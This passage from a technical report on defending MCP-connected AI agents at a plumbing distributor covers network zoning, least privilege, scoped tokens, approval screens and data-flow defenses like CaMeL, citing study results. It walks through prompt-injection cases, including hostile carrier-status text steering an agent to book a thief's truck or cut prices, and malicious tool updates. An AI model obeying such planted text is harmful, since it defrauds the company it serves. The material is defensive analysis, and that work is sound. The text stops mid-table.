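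Injury generally requires access below the WMS, but an attacker with permission to edit product records could also cause it. The distributor's workers lift some cartons by hand and may rely on the recorded weight when deciding whether to get help. The distributor might also sell drain cleaners that it must store apart from other chemicals. If an attacker falsified the weight or the storage rule, the gates and emergency stops would not prevent the resulting accident. No published test or incident covers this possibility, and the distributor's agent has no tool for editing product records.

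### Past warehouse outages

Recent cyberattacks show how much companies depend on warehouse and fulfillment systems. None of them ran through an AI agent. Rodríguez García and Ponce (2025), in *Supply chains under (cyber) attack*, describe three cases:

- In late 2023 an attack shut down the WMS at Ace Hardware. The company could not fulfill orders anywhere in the United States, and its losses ran to millions of dollars.
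- In November 2024 attackers compromised the cloud platform of Blue Yonder, which supplies software to large retailers. Most of the British warehouses of the supermarket chain Morrisons had to return to manual processes. The attack also affected Starbucks stores in the United States.
- In June 2025 an attack halted the fulfillment systems of United Natural Foods (UNFI), one of North America's largest grocery distributors, for almost 10 days. Shelves emptied at many Whole Foods stores. UNFI estimated the cost at $350 million or more in lost sales, and it also had to pay for manual operations and outside experts.

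Rodríguez García and Ponce give both a duration and a loss figure for only one of the three cases, UNFI. The $350 million is lost sales, so the lost profit would be smaller. The Blue Yonder case is the most relevant to tool connections run by outside companies, because one supplier's problem spread to customers that had no other link to each other.

These cases help estimate the cost of losing a whole system, which is more than an attacker could achieve with the distributor's two warehouse tools. They are less useful for estimating the harm from false stock records, because a company may use those for weeks without noticing, whereas everyone in the building knows within minutes when a WMS goes down and can switch to paper.

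An outage and false stock counts need different remedies. Rodríguez García and Ponce, who drew on more than 40 interviews, recommend running copies of critical systems in parallel, including one that can work offline. A second warehouse management system would help the distributor during an outage. But if it copied every change from the first, it would also copy the attacker's false stock counts. To correct those, the distributor would need older backups and a record of each change, and might have to count the goods again.

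### Where language models belong

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This joint guidance covers machine learning, language models and agents. It uses the Purdue model, a common way of dividing industrial systems into levels from the machinery up to the business network.

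The table matches the levels to the distributor's systems. The matches are an inference, since the guidance doesn't discuss warehouses specifically.

| Level | Distributor's systems | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Motors, scanners, light barriers | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | Small predictive models that detect faults or help maintain a safe state |
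| 2: local supervision | Warehouse control system | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Execution software, perhaps the WMS | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | ERP software, pricing engine, TMS, often the WMS | Language models and agents that improve business processes |

CISA says companies typically use language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially with data exported from the machinery's network, but it doesn't ban the models from lower levels. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology because the models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to make sure the equipment can return to ordinary automation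 or manual operation if the AI fails.

The warehouse management system (WMS) is hard to assign to one level. It holds business records, which suggests level 4, but its tasks set machinery in motion. If the distributor treats the WMS as ordinary business software, the distributor may give an agent write access without asking anyone who understands the cranes and conveyors.

The guidance is voluntary and addresses critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. A plumbing distributor may not qualify, but the reasoning applies to any company whose software moves heavy equipment.

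### Keeping the control network separate

A company can divide its network into zones, groups of systems with similar security needs. A firewall at the edge of each zone allows only the traffic that the company has approved. The distributor could put its agent, ERP software and WMS in a business zone, and its control system and PLCs in a control zone. A buffer zone between them, often called a demilitarized zone, would prevent programs in the business zone from connecting directly to a machine.

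The agencies prefer arrangements in which the control network sends data out and AI systems have no standing access back in. At the distributor, this could work in three steps:

1. The control system regularly sends carton locations and fault reports to a server in the buffer zone.
2. The server stores a copy and logs each transfer.
3. The agent reads the copy when a planner asks about an order.

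A firewall can enforce the direction of this traffic, but an attacker might find a flaw in it or change its settings. A data diode is stronger because its hardware can carry data only one way, so an attacker who took over the server in the buffer zone could not send a command back through it. Industrial Cyber's *Adapting NIST SP 800-82r3 to tackle complexity of cyber threats* quotes an executive at the company Fend as saying that NIST's guide makes a "major case" for dividing networks and names data diodes as a useful component.

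A one-way flow of outgoing data suits an agent that only answers questions. But the control system also needs tasks from the WMS, so the distributor would need a separate inward path. It could accept messages only from the WMS and only in a fixed format, such as a task number, a carton number and a destination. The agent's own account would have no access to that path.

This is harder to arrange with a product like SAP's, in which the WMS communicates directly with each PLC at its network address. SAP's *Controlling the Material Flow System (MFS)* presents the lack of a separate control unit as an advantage because the company has fewer interfaces to maintain. But the same program then holds the business records and sends commands to machinery. An attacker who gained full control of the server running it, and not just the agent's account, would have a path into the control network.

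The narrow path would block a command to change a crane's speed, because the format doesn't include such commands. It would still carry the task for a fraudulent order released by an agent that an attacker had steered. The WMS would have created that task in the correct format, so a firewall would have no basis for rejecting it.

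## Restricting which connections, tools and credentials an agent may use

A company can reduce an attacker's reach by giving its agents fewer connections, fewer tools and credentials with fewer permissions. This follows the principle of least privilege, one of eight rules for protecting data in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this rule, every program and every user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) still used a page from that paper to teach computer security.

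Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. They also recommended denying access unless someone has expressly allowed it, because people soon complain when a list of permitted actions wrongly blocks their work, but may not notice when a list of forbidden actions omits something it should block. They advised checking every request and being skeptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

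At the plumbing distributor, each of the agent's six write tools is useful for some job, but no job needs all six. When a planner asks whether an order will arrive by Friday, the agent only has to look up a shipment, but it still has the tools to change prices and release orders while it reads the carrier-status service's response.

### An approved list of servers

The simplest restriction is a list of servers that agents may use, and the host refuses all others. The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommends approving particular versions of tools and checking regularly that they are still safe.

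A list can keep out impostors such as the fake PostgreSQL server. Because that package ran its code when installed, the company would have to enforce the list on employees' computers and not just in the agent's settings. The list should also identify each server by its exact package source and version, or its exact web address, rather than by name alone. The NSA describes software that looked up tools by name in public registries or local files, so attackers could load their own code by giving it a matching name.

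An approved server can later become malicious. The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp worked properly, so a careful reviewer could have approved any of them. If approval had covered only the version reviewed, the malicious update would have needed another review, and the reviewer would have had to spot one added line of code. The distributor can't limit approval to one version of its carrier-status service, because that service runs on another company's computers. A list of approved servers also doesn't help when a legitimate server passes on a malicious email or error report.

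The joint guidance warns that an agent may gain unintended access through an outdated or incomplete list. Employees may also install servers without telling anyone, so the NSA advises companies to scan their networks for unauthorized servers.

### Pinned tool definitions

To pin a server's tool definitions, a company computes a fingerprint of each one when it approves the server. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the tool's name, description or input format. Each time the host fetches the definitions, it computes the fingerprints again and withholds any tool whose fingerprint has changed until someone reviews it.

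This would have stopped the version of the WhatsApp demonstration in which the hostile server replaced a harmless definition after the user approved it. The current revision of MCP, from July 2026, should make pinning easier. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's list of tools may no longer differ between connections, and the server should return the tools in a consistent order. The stated purpose of the fixed order is to let clients store the list, but it should also reduce false alarms. Notices of changes cannot replace pinning, because a hostile server could withhold them.

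Pinning does not catch a tool definition that was already hostile when the company approved it, hostile text in tool results or changes to the server's code. It also misses changes to what a permission covers. The Model Context Protocol lists as a common mistake changing a scope's meaning without giving it a new version. If a scope for reading shipments were later extended to customer contracts, every fingerprint would still match.

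The main drawback is the work of reviewing legitimate changes. Shipwell's connector lists more than 90 tools, and a reviewer who has approved dozens of harmless rewordings may stop reading later changes closely.

### A separate identity for each agent

The joint guidance recommends making each agent a separate "principal" with its own keys or certificates. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity that receives permissions, and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system." Suppose the distributor's planning agent shared an account with a second agent that handled returns. Anyone who stole the account's key would have the permissions of both, the TMS logs wouldn't show which agent had made a change, and canceling the key would stop both agents. With separate keys, the theft would affect only one agent. The guidance also advises companies to keep a register of agents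 and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it.

MCP alone doesn't give each agent an identity of this kind. A client can identify itself with a web address that leads to a description of the software. Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that this doesn't authenticate a particular agent, since two planners running the same program could present the same address. MCP's documentation also warns that a hostile program on a user's computer can present a legitimate client's address. The user sees a familiar name on the approval screen, but the hostile program receives the response.

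A separate identity doesn't prevent steering, since a steered agent acts under its own name. But it makes it practical to divide one agent with many permissions into several with few. The distributor could divide its agent like this:

| Agent | Connections | Write tools |
|---|---|---|
| Late shipments | Carrier-status service, TMS | 2 |
| Stock problems | WMS | 2 |
| Prices | Pricing engine | 1 |
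| Correspondence | Email | 1 |

A hostile carrier-status service could then steer the model into using at most two write tools, instead of six. It could no longer change a price or release an order, but it could still cause a theft, because the two remaining tools assign carriers and change delivery stops. It might also receive the distributor's carrier rates if the model copied them into a status request.

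The division works only if hostile text can't pass between the agents. If the late-shipments agent wrote a summary for the correspondence agent, the summary might include an instruction from the carrier-status service. The joint guidance therefore recommends strict controls on handoffs. The distributor could limit them to fixed fields, such as a shipment number and an expected date, or have the planner pass information between the agents.

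### Tokens with a named recipient

A stolen access token does less damage if it works at only one server, permits only a few actions and expires quickly. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client obtains a token. Suppose the distributor's login service (the "authorization server" in the standard) issues tokens for both the carrier-status server and the TMS server, and the late-shipments agent has never used the carrier-status server before.

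1. The client sends a request without a token. The carrier-status server refuses it and returns the address of a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts. It can also name the scope the client needs, such as permission to read shipment status.
2. The client reads the document and finds the distributor's login service.
3. The client opens the planner's browser at the login service. Its request includes the scope and the web address of the carrier-status server, which is the intended recipient of the token. It also creates a one-time secret and sends a scrambled version of it.
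4. The planner logs in and approves the request. The login service returns a temporary code, and the client checks that the response came from the service it expected.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It names the carrier-status server again and reveals the one-time secret, so a thief who had intercepted only the code couldn't use it.
6. The client sends the token with every request. Each time, the carrier-status server checks that the token is valid and that it is the intended recipient.

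Suppose a thief takes over the carrier-status server, copies the token and presents it to the TMS server. The same login service issued the token, and it hasn't expired, but the TMS server refuses the request because the token contains another server's address instead of the TMS server's. The table shows how a properly built TMS server would respond to this token and three others.

| Token presented to the TMS server | Request | Response |
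|---|---|---|
| Copied carrier-status token | Assign a carrier | Refuses, because the recipient is wrong |
| Expired TMS token | View a shipment | Refuses, because the token is no longer valid |
| TMS token with a read-only scope | Assign a carrier | Refuses, because the scope is too narrow |
| TMS token with a scope for assigning carriers | Assign a thief's carrier, after hostile text has steered the agent | Accepts |

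The last row shows a case this protection doesn't cover. The late-shipments agent holds valid tokens for both servers because its job requires both, so an attacker who steers it can reach the TMS without stealing a token. Dissanayaka makes the same point about consent. The user gives it once, when the client obtains the token, and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user didn't foresee.

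An agent that starts with a read-only token may later obtain a broader one. When a server refuses a request because the token's scope is too narrow, it should name the missing scope. MCP recommends that a client acting for a user then request a token that includes it. A steered agent could therefore trigger an approval request, and a planner expecting to rebook a load might accept it. The client requests the old and new scopes together, so its permissions tend to accumulate. The distributor can prevent this by configuring its login service never to grant certain scopes to certain agents.

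The recipient check also depends on the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to name the recipient even if the authorization server doesn't support the feature. In that case, the token may not contain a recipient, and the TMS server has to verify another way that the token was meant for it, or refuse it.

Short access token lifetimes help most against stolen old tokens. If tokens last 15 minutes, a thief who finds one in last week's logs can't use it. But 15 minutes is long enough to assign a carrier, and a malicious program on the planner's computer could copy each new token as it arrived. The program might also steal the refresh token, which a client uses to get new access tokens without another login. The authorization server has to replace the refresh token regularly for clients that can't keep a permanent secret, such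 as desktop programs.

These rules apply only to servers that clients reach over the web. A server that uses standard input and output on the user's own machine should instead take its credentials from its environment, such as a settings file. The API key in the small logistics package on Socket is one such credential, and keys like it may never expire.

### Why servers must not forward tokens

The TMS server needs authorization for its own requests to the transport system behind it. MCP forbids it from forwarding the agent's token, so it has to obtain a separate one from an authorization server that the transport system trusts.

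If the distributor's TMS server forwarded tokens anyway, the transport system would have to accept tokens meant for a different recipient. Anyone who held the agent's token could then contact the transport system directly and bypass every limit in the TMS server, such as a cap on bookings per hour. The transport system might also treat a token as already checked by the TMS server when it hadn't been. If each program in a longer chain forwarded the same token, an attacker who compromised any of them could use it to access the others.

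A compromised TMS server is still dangerous when tokens are separate, because it holds the second token. If that token permits everything the transport system can do, the attacker can do all of it too. Least privilege therefore applies to the server's credential as much as to the agent's.

### Permissions that are too broad or too old

Software companies often make it easier to grant full access than limited access. The NSA gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, a service where developers store code in collections called repositories. Users gave the server's tools blanket permission to act for them, which could include reading and writing in all their repositories, public and private. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private material into a public repository. The NSA cites research by Invariant Labs, and its list of cases includes both weaknesses that researchers found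 and ones that attackers exploited.

A short token lifetime or a named recipient wouldn't have helped, because the tools used a valid permission at the right service. The user needed to limit the permission to particular repositories, and to read-only access unless the task required writing. For the distributor, a token might cover only one warehouse's shipments.

MCP's authorization procedure can produce access tokens with broad permissions. If a server doesn't name the scope it needs, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. A general-purpose client lacks the information to determine which permissions a transport or pricing task requires, so the authorization server and the user choose which to grant. Model Context Protocol advises developers to publish only a minimal set of scopes and describes publishing all of them as a common mistake.

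Permissions can also outlast the reason for them. In the joint guidance's hypothetical customer support case, the agent kept relying on stored authorization decisions after an attacker had taken over the scheduling component. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about relying on stored results and said that a system that does so must update them whenever the permission changes.

Checking each request would not have been enough if the component still had its broad access, because the result would have been the same every time. The check is useful when it applies a narrower rule to a sensitive action, or when staff have reduced the component's permissions. If the system stores access decisions, a reduction might not take effect until someone restarts it, whereas tokens that expire after 15 minutes limit the delay to 15 minutes. For a similar reason, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four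 times* (Dhamsania, 2026) advises developers to fetch credentials for each call instead of keeping them in memory from startup.

### How MCP's authorization rules changed

MCP began as a way to connect tools on a user's own machine, and its first version had no authorization framework. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the protocol's early revisions, and the official change lists cover the later ones.

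| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 5, 2024 | None; developers had to devise their own |
| March 26, 2025 | Introduced OAuth 2.1 for servers reached over the web |
| June 18, 2025 | Required clients to name a token's recipient and servers to check it |
| November 25, 2025 | Preferred that clients identify themselves with a web address; added another way to find the authorization server |
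| July 28, 2026 | Required clients to check which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies it; tied client credentials to one authorization server; removed sessions |

Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from March 2025, but this requirement applies only to servers that choose to use authorization. Authorization is optional under the official rules for June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026.

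The July check on the source of a response matters when an attacker starts from a weak connection. Suppose the carrier-status company ran its own authorization server and an attacker took it over. The attacker could try to make the client mistakenly send that server a code that the distributor's login service had issued for the TMS. A client that compares the sender's identity with the one it recorded will reject the response. However, authorization servers are encouraged but not required to identify themselves, and the check can't protect a login service that doesn't.

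Many servers have not kept up with the rules. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 working MCP servers on the internet and recorded how each controlled access:

| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the open servers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses. Fixed tokens can be nearly as weak as having no token. *Exposed by Design* reports that many such tokens its researchers documented were predictable or empty. It also counted 687 tools that let users run operating-system commands without logging in.

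Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The result doesn't represent all 2,428 servers, because the researchers could test only those that let any client register itself automatically. They had to leave out 316 servers that were behind strict company access controls and may have been better protected. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the tested servers. The July revision discourages automatic registration but still allows it for compatibility.

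### The NSA's complaints and the July revision

The NSA published its criticisms of MCP in May 2026, when the November 2025 revision of the standard was current. It objected that authorization was optional, that MCP had no way to exchange role-based permissions, and that it did not manage token lifetimes.

The July revision doesn't change the first point. A server with no login at all still complies with MCP.

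On roles, the NSA wanted the parts of a system to exchange permissions when they connect, so that each could verify what the others were allowed to do. It also noted that many servers don't distinguish between creating, reading, updating and deleting records. Developers can make this distinction with scopes, but they could already do so under the November rules, and the July release of Model Context Protocol (MCP) added no roles. The release did include Enterprise Managed Authorization as an official extension, which is optional, like all MCP extensions.

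The NSA's complaint that the core specification required no management of a token's life was slightly overstated, because the November revision already required authorization servers to replace the refresh tokens of clients that can't keep a secret. The July revision kept this rule and added that clients must store refresh tokens confidentially. Most of the complaint still stands, because short-lived access tokens are only recommended, with no maximum lifetime, and the authorization rules don't include a procedure for canceling a token early.

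The July specification removed sessions from the protocol, which resolved one of the NSA's concerns, the theft of session identifiers. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that this created a new problem by moving enforcement "from the protocol to your endpoints and developers." A server that needs to link several calls now gives the model a handle, such as the number of a draft booking, and the model includes it in later calls. Because the handle is part of the conversation, hostile text might get the model to disclose it. Kale warns that an attacker could then use the handle as a credential.

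A stolen handle alone would give access only on a server that breaks the Model Context Protocol's rules, which forbid servers from treating a handle as proof of identity. The protocol also recommends tying each handle to the user who created it. If the carrier-status service obtained the number of a draft booking, a properly built TMS server would still refuse a request that came without a TMS token. Stolen session identifiers posed a similar danger before July, but even then clients had to send a token with every request, including requests within a session.

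Descope, which sells identity software, concludes that authorization "remains mostly the same, with additive changes." The official documents support this view more than Kale's broader claim. Developers were already responsible for deciding whether to check identity, which the NSA had complained about. Kale is right that handles create extra work. A model can read a handle but normally couldn't read a session identifier, and a developer updating an older server now has to write the ownership check.

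### Checks at each server or at a gateway

A company can rely on each server to enforce its access restrictions, or it can send every call through a gateway, a program between the agents and the servers. When each server does its own checks, its protection depends on its developer. If the pricing server's developer forgot to check which server a token was issued for, the TMS server's more careful checks wouldn't protect prices.

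A gateway can apply the same approved list, pinned definitions and permissions to all the servers, and keep one log. The July revision makes this easier by requiring the client to put the tool's name in a header, a label at the start of a web request. A gateway can therefore block the carrier-assignment tool for one agent without reading the rest of the message. But if it reads only the header, it relies on the server to reject a message whose contents name a different tool. The revision includes an error code for such mismatches.

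Dhamsania recommends a gateway for any company with more than a handful of servers and writes that Microsoft and the NSA independently reached the same answer. That overstates the NSA's support. The agency suggests using ordinary proxies and firewalls to carry out its advice, but warns that security proxies designed for MCP "remain limited and are still maturing" and calls for caution with sensitive data.

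A gateway can also become the most valuable target. If the distributor's gateway acts as an MCP server, it can't forward the agents' tokens, so it has to obtain its own for the TMS, WMS, pricing engine and email. An attacker who took over the gateway could use all six write tools directly, without having to manipulate a model, and might be able to delete the evidence. Model Context Protocol describes a related danger with proxies on a user's machine, where an attacker who steals a proxy's token can make the proxy start any program.

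The distributor could reduce this risk with a gateway that inspects requests on their way to each server but has no tokens of its own. The client would obtain a token for the TMS server, and the gateway would forward it without storing it. Someone who controlled the gateway could still copy tokens, but only those in use at the time, and each would work at only one server until it expired. This design is an inference from how the tokens work.

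The joint guidance recommends deciding centrally on each action but also warns against depending on a single security mechanism. A system can follow both recommendations if the servers still check tokens after the gateway approves a call, and if the log is on a separate system that the gateway can add to but not edit. A flaw in the gateway would then not automatically give an attacker access to the TMS.

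Neither arrangement would stop a hostile carrier-status service from getting the late-shipments agent to book a thief's truck. The booking would pass the checks at the gateway and the TMS server because it would involve an approved server, an unchanged tool definition, a known agent and a valid token. To catch it, one of them would have to check which carrier the agent had chosen.

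## Restricting what a permitted call can do

A call can be malicious even if it has a valid token and stays within the token's scope. A company therefore also has to check the call's contents, such as the carrier, price or number of items, or control the information that led the agent to make the call.

The company can't rely on the model alone to restrict calls. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), even the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted only 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% with the largest budget. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to get models to reveal secrets, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held, through 15,000 attacks, was program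 code that checked each answer before the user received it. The test involved leaked secrets, not changed records, but program code can check a price or a quantity in the same way, and it doesn't follow instructions hidden in the text it checks.

### Limits on values and volume

A value limit restricts how much a call can change a number, and a volume limit restricts how many records an agent can change in a given period. The pricing engine, the server program or a gateway can enforce either limit, as long as the agent can't edit the limit.

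Suppose the plumbing distributor sells 40,000 items at $50 each, and customers buy three units of each item every hour. An attacker changes the prices, and staff notice four hours later. The lost revenue is:

$$\text{loss} = \text{items} \times \text{units per hour} \times \text{hours} \times \text{price} \times \text{fraction cut}$$

If the attacker can reduce every price to zero, the loss is 40,000 × 3 × 4 × $50 × 1, or $24 million. If the agent can change only 200 items before a person has to approve more, and can't lower any price by more than 5%, the loss falls to 200 × 3 × 4 × $50 × 0.05, or $6,000.

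| Limits | Items changed | Price cut | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 100% | $24,000,000 |
| 5% price limit only | 40,000 | 5% | $1,200,000 |
| 200-item limit only | 200 | 100% | $120,000 |
| Both | 200 | 5% | $6,000 |

This calculation holds sales volume fixed, but demand would rise as prices fell. At a price of zero, customers might order all the stock in the warehouse. A 5% discount would attract far fewer extra orders, so the limits probably save more than the table shows.

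The $6,000 figure is also based on all items selling equally well. If the attacker picked 200 popular items that each sold 60 units an hour, the loss would be $120,000 even with both limits.

The 5% limit should compare each new price with the last price that a person approved. If it uses the current price, an attacker can cut the same price repeatedly, and 14 cuts of 5% will more than halve it. The 200-item limit should count all of the agent's changes over a day, because an attacker could get around a limit that resets with each conversation. A separate program should check the results, because a price floor inside the pricing software can fail along with that software, as happened in the 2014 penny sales.

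Limits also interfere with legitimate work. If a supplier raises its prices by 12%, or the distributor holds a clearance sale, someone will have to approve the changes. Huang and colleagues recommend limiting how often each user can call a tool, but they didn't test how many attacks this stops or how much work it delays.

Volume limits are less useful for freight, because a thief needs only one false booking, which a cap of ten rebookings an hour would allow. The distributor could instead let the agent rebook only loads worth less than $20,000, and only with carriers that have completed at least 50 deliveries for the company. It could also restrict new delivery stops to addresses already on the customer's account. A planner would handle any other rebooking or new stop.

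### What an approver needs to see

A person who approves a call may not know enough to recognize an attack. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hostile note from a vendor leads the agent to copy individual invoice records into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal, so the user can recognize the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

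Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each screen. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

| Information on the screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
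| Exact inputs, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the overall effect linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The benefit of the statement and links is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took twice as long as with the simplest screen.

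For a carrier change, a similar screen would show the planner's original request, the old and new carriers, the value of the load and the source of the reported delay. It should also display long inputs in full, because Huang and colleagues found that users of Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline had to scroll sideways to read them. The same weakness hid the stolen chats in the WhatsApp demonstration.

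### Why approval at installation isn't enough

When users approve a tool at installation, they approve it only as it is then. The NSA warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without further user approval.

Pinning would send a changed tool definition back to a reviewer, but a planner who approves a carrier-assignment tool at installation still doesn't know which carriers the agent will choose. To catch a carrier controlled by a thief, someone has to see the actual inputs of the individual call before approving it. The software must then carry out exactly that call, and ask again if the inputs change after approval.

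### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to approval requests as the number of requests grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

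*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in real code reviews. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. The agents' code may have improved over the period, so some of the change could be justified trust.

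Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents that work with files, and automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them.

Companies could try to reduce the number of requests by having users set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this on 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised 18 actions by a simulated agent, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

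The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

Approving each action worked best in Yan's study, but 18 requests may be too few to tire reviewers much. A distributor whose planners handle hundreds of shipments a day should therefore save approval for unusual or expensive actions. Calls within the company's limits could go ahead automatically, and the system could refuse some types of call outright.

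### Automated review of calls

A second model can review calls in place of a person. Anthropic's reviewer, called auto mode, checks whether a call is destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helped. An equivalent reviewer from OpenAI reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

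In a harder test by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic, which has an interest in promoting its product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. All these tests involved coding or browser tasks, and a reviewer might find a dangerous command easier to recognize than a harmful carrier assignment that looks plausible.

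### Separating reading from writing

A company can also keep untrusted text away from the model that decides which changes to make. Simon Willison proposed a design in which one model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and a second model can call tools but never receives that text. An attacker may still steer the first model, but it can't call a tool to book a truck.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this design by tracking where each piece of data came from. Suppose a planner asks an agent to check a shipment of copper pipe and, if it is late, move it to the next carrier in the routing guide and email the customer. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

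1. A planning model reads the request and the tool definitions. It writes a short program that checks the shipment's status and, if it is late, finds the next carrier, assigns it and sends the email.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It calls the carrier-status tool and stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.
3. If the answer is free text, a second model with no tools extracts the status from it.
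4. The software labels each value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Values derived from untrusted data keep a record of that origin.
5. Before each tool call, the software applies the company's rules to these labels. One rule might require a carrier's name to come from the routing guide, and another might prevent carrier rates from going to an outside email address.

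An instruction hidden in the carrier-status service's answer can't add a step to the program, because the planning model has already written it. But a false report of a delay would still make the program change carriers. CaMeL therefore protects against hostile instructions much better than against false data.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. Across 949 attack cases on each of five models, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but the benefit depended heavily on the model. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 1.5% to zero for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that it might not resist attacks that adapt.

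CaMeL also lowered the completion rate on a separate set of 112 professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, the drop was 13.4 points, or roughly one more failed task in every seven or eight. The researchers tested CaMeL without company rules like those in step 5, and strict rules might block more legitimate work.

All the successful attacks against CaMeL happened when one agent passed untrusted text to another, and the receiving agent treated the text as an instruction from its user. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. It stopped all the attacks but lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

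CaMeL also relies on trustworthy tool definitions, because the planning model reads them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MINDGUARD* that a malicious definition can corrupt the plan before the program starts. The distributor would still need to pin its definitions or write them itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose detecting such attacks by measuring how much each definition influences the model's choice of tool, but this requires access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

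### Less costly ways to track data

Other designs use similar ideas but interfere less with ordinary work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) compared ten defenses using an automated attacker that revised its text after each attempt. CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. Progent limits the agent to the tool calls that the user's request requires, and ROPE accepts a sensitive input only if it can trace the value back to the user. In the main tests, no more than 11% of attacks succeeded against either design for any type of task. These tests used older or smaller models, and Ma led the development of ROPE, so independent tests would be useful.

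Filters that try to detect hostile text have failed against attackers who adapt. One filter blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded when Ma and colleagues used an attacker that revised its text.

How a planner words a request can also affect the risk. Fixed attacks against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user's request left the choice of action to outside text, such as a list of tasks on a web page, and 63.9% of the time or less when the user named the action. A planner would probably be safer asking the agent to move a particular shipment to a named carrier than asking it to do whatever the carriers' messages require.

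Hossain and colleagues let the agent read untrusted text but track what it does with the information. Their monitor records the origin of each file and blocks calls that would break the user's original restrictions. They tested it with two small models, using 120 attack runs and 120 ordinary runs for each:

| Model | Harmful actions without blocking | Harmful actions with blocking | Ordinary tasks completed without blocking | Ordinary tasks completed with blocking |
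|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 6 | 104 | 100 |
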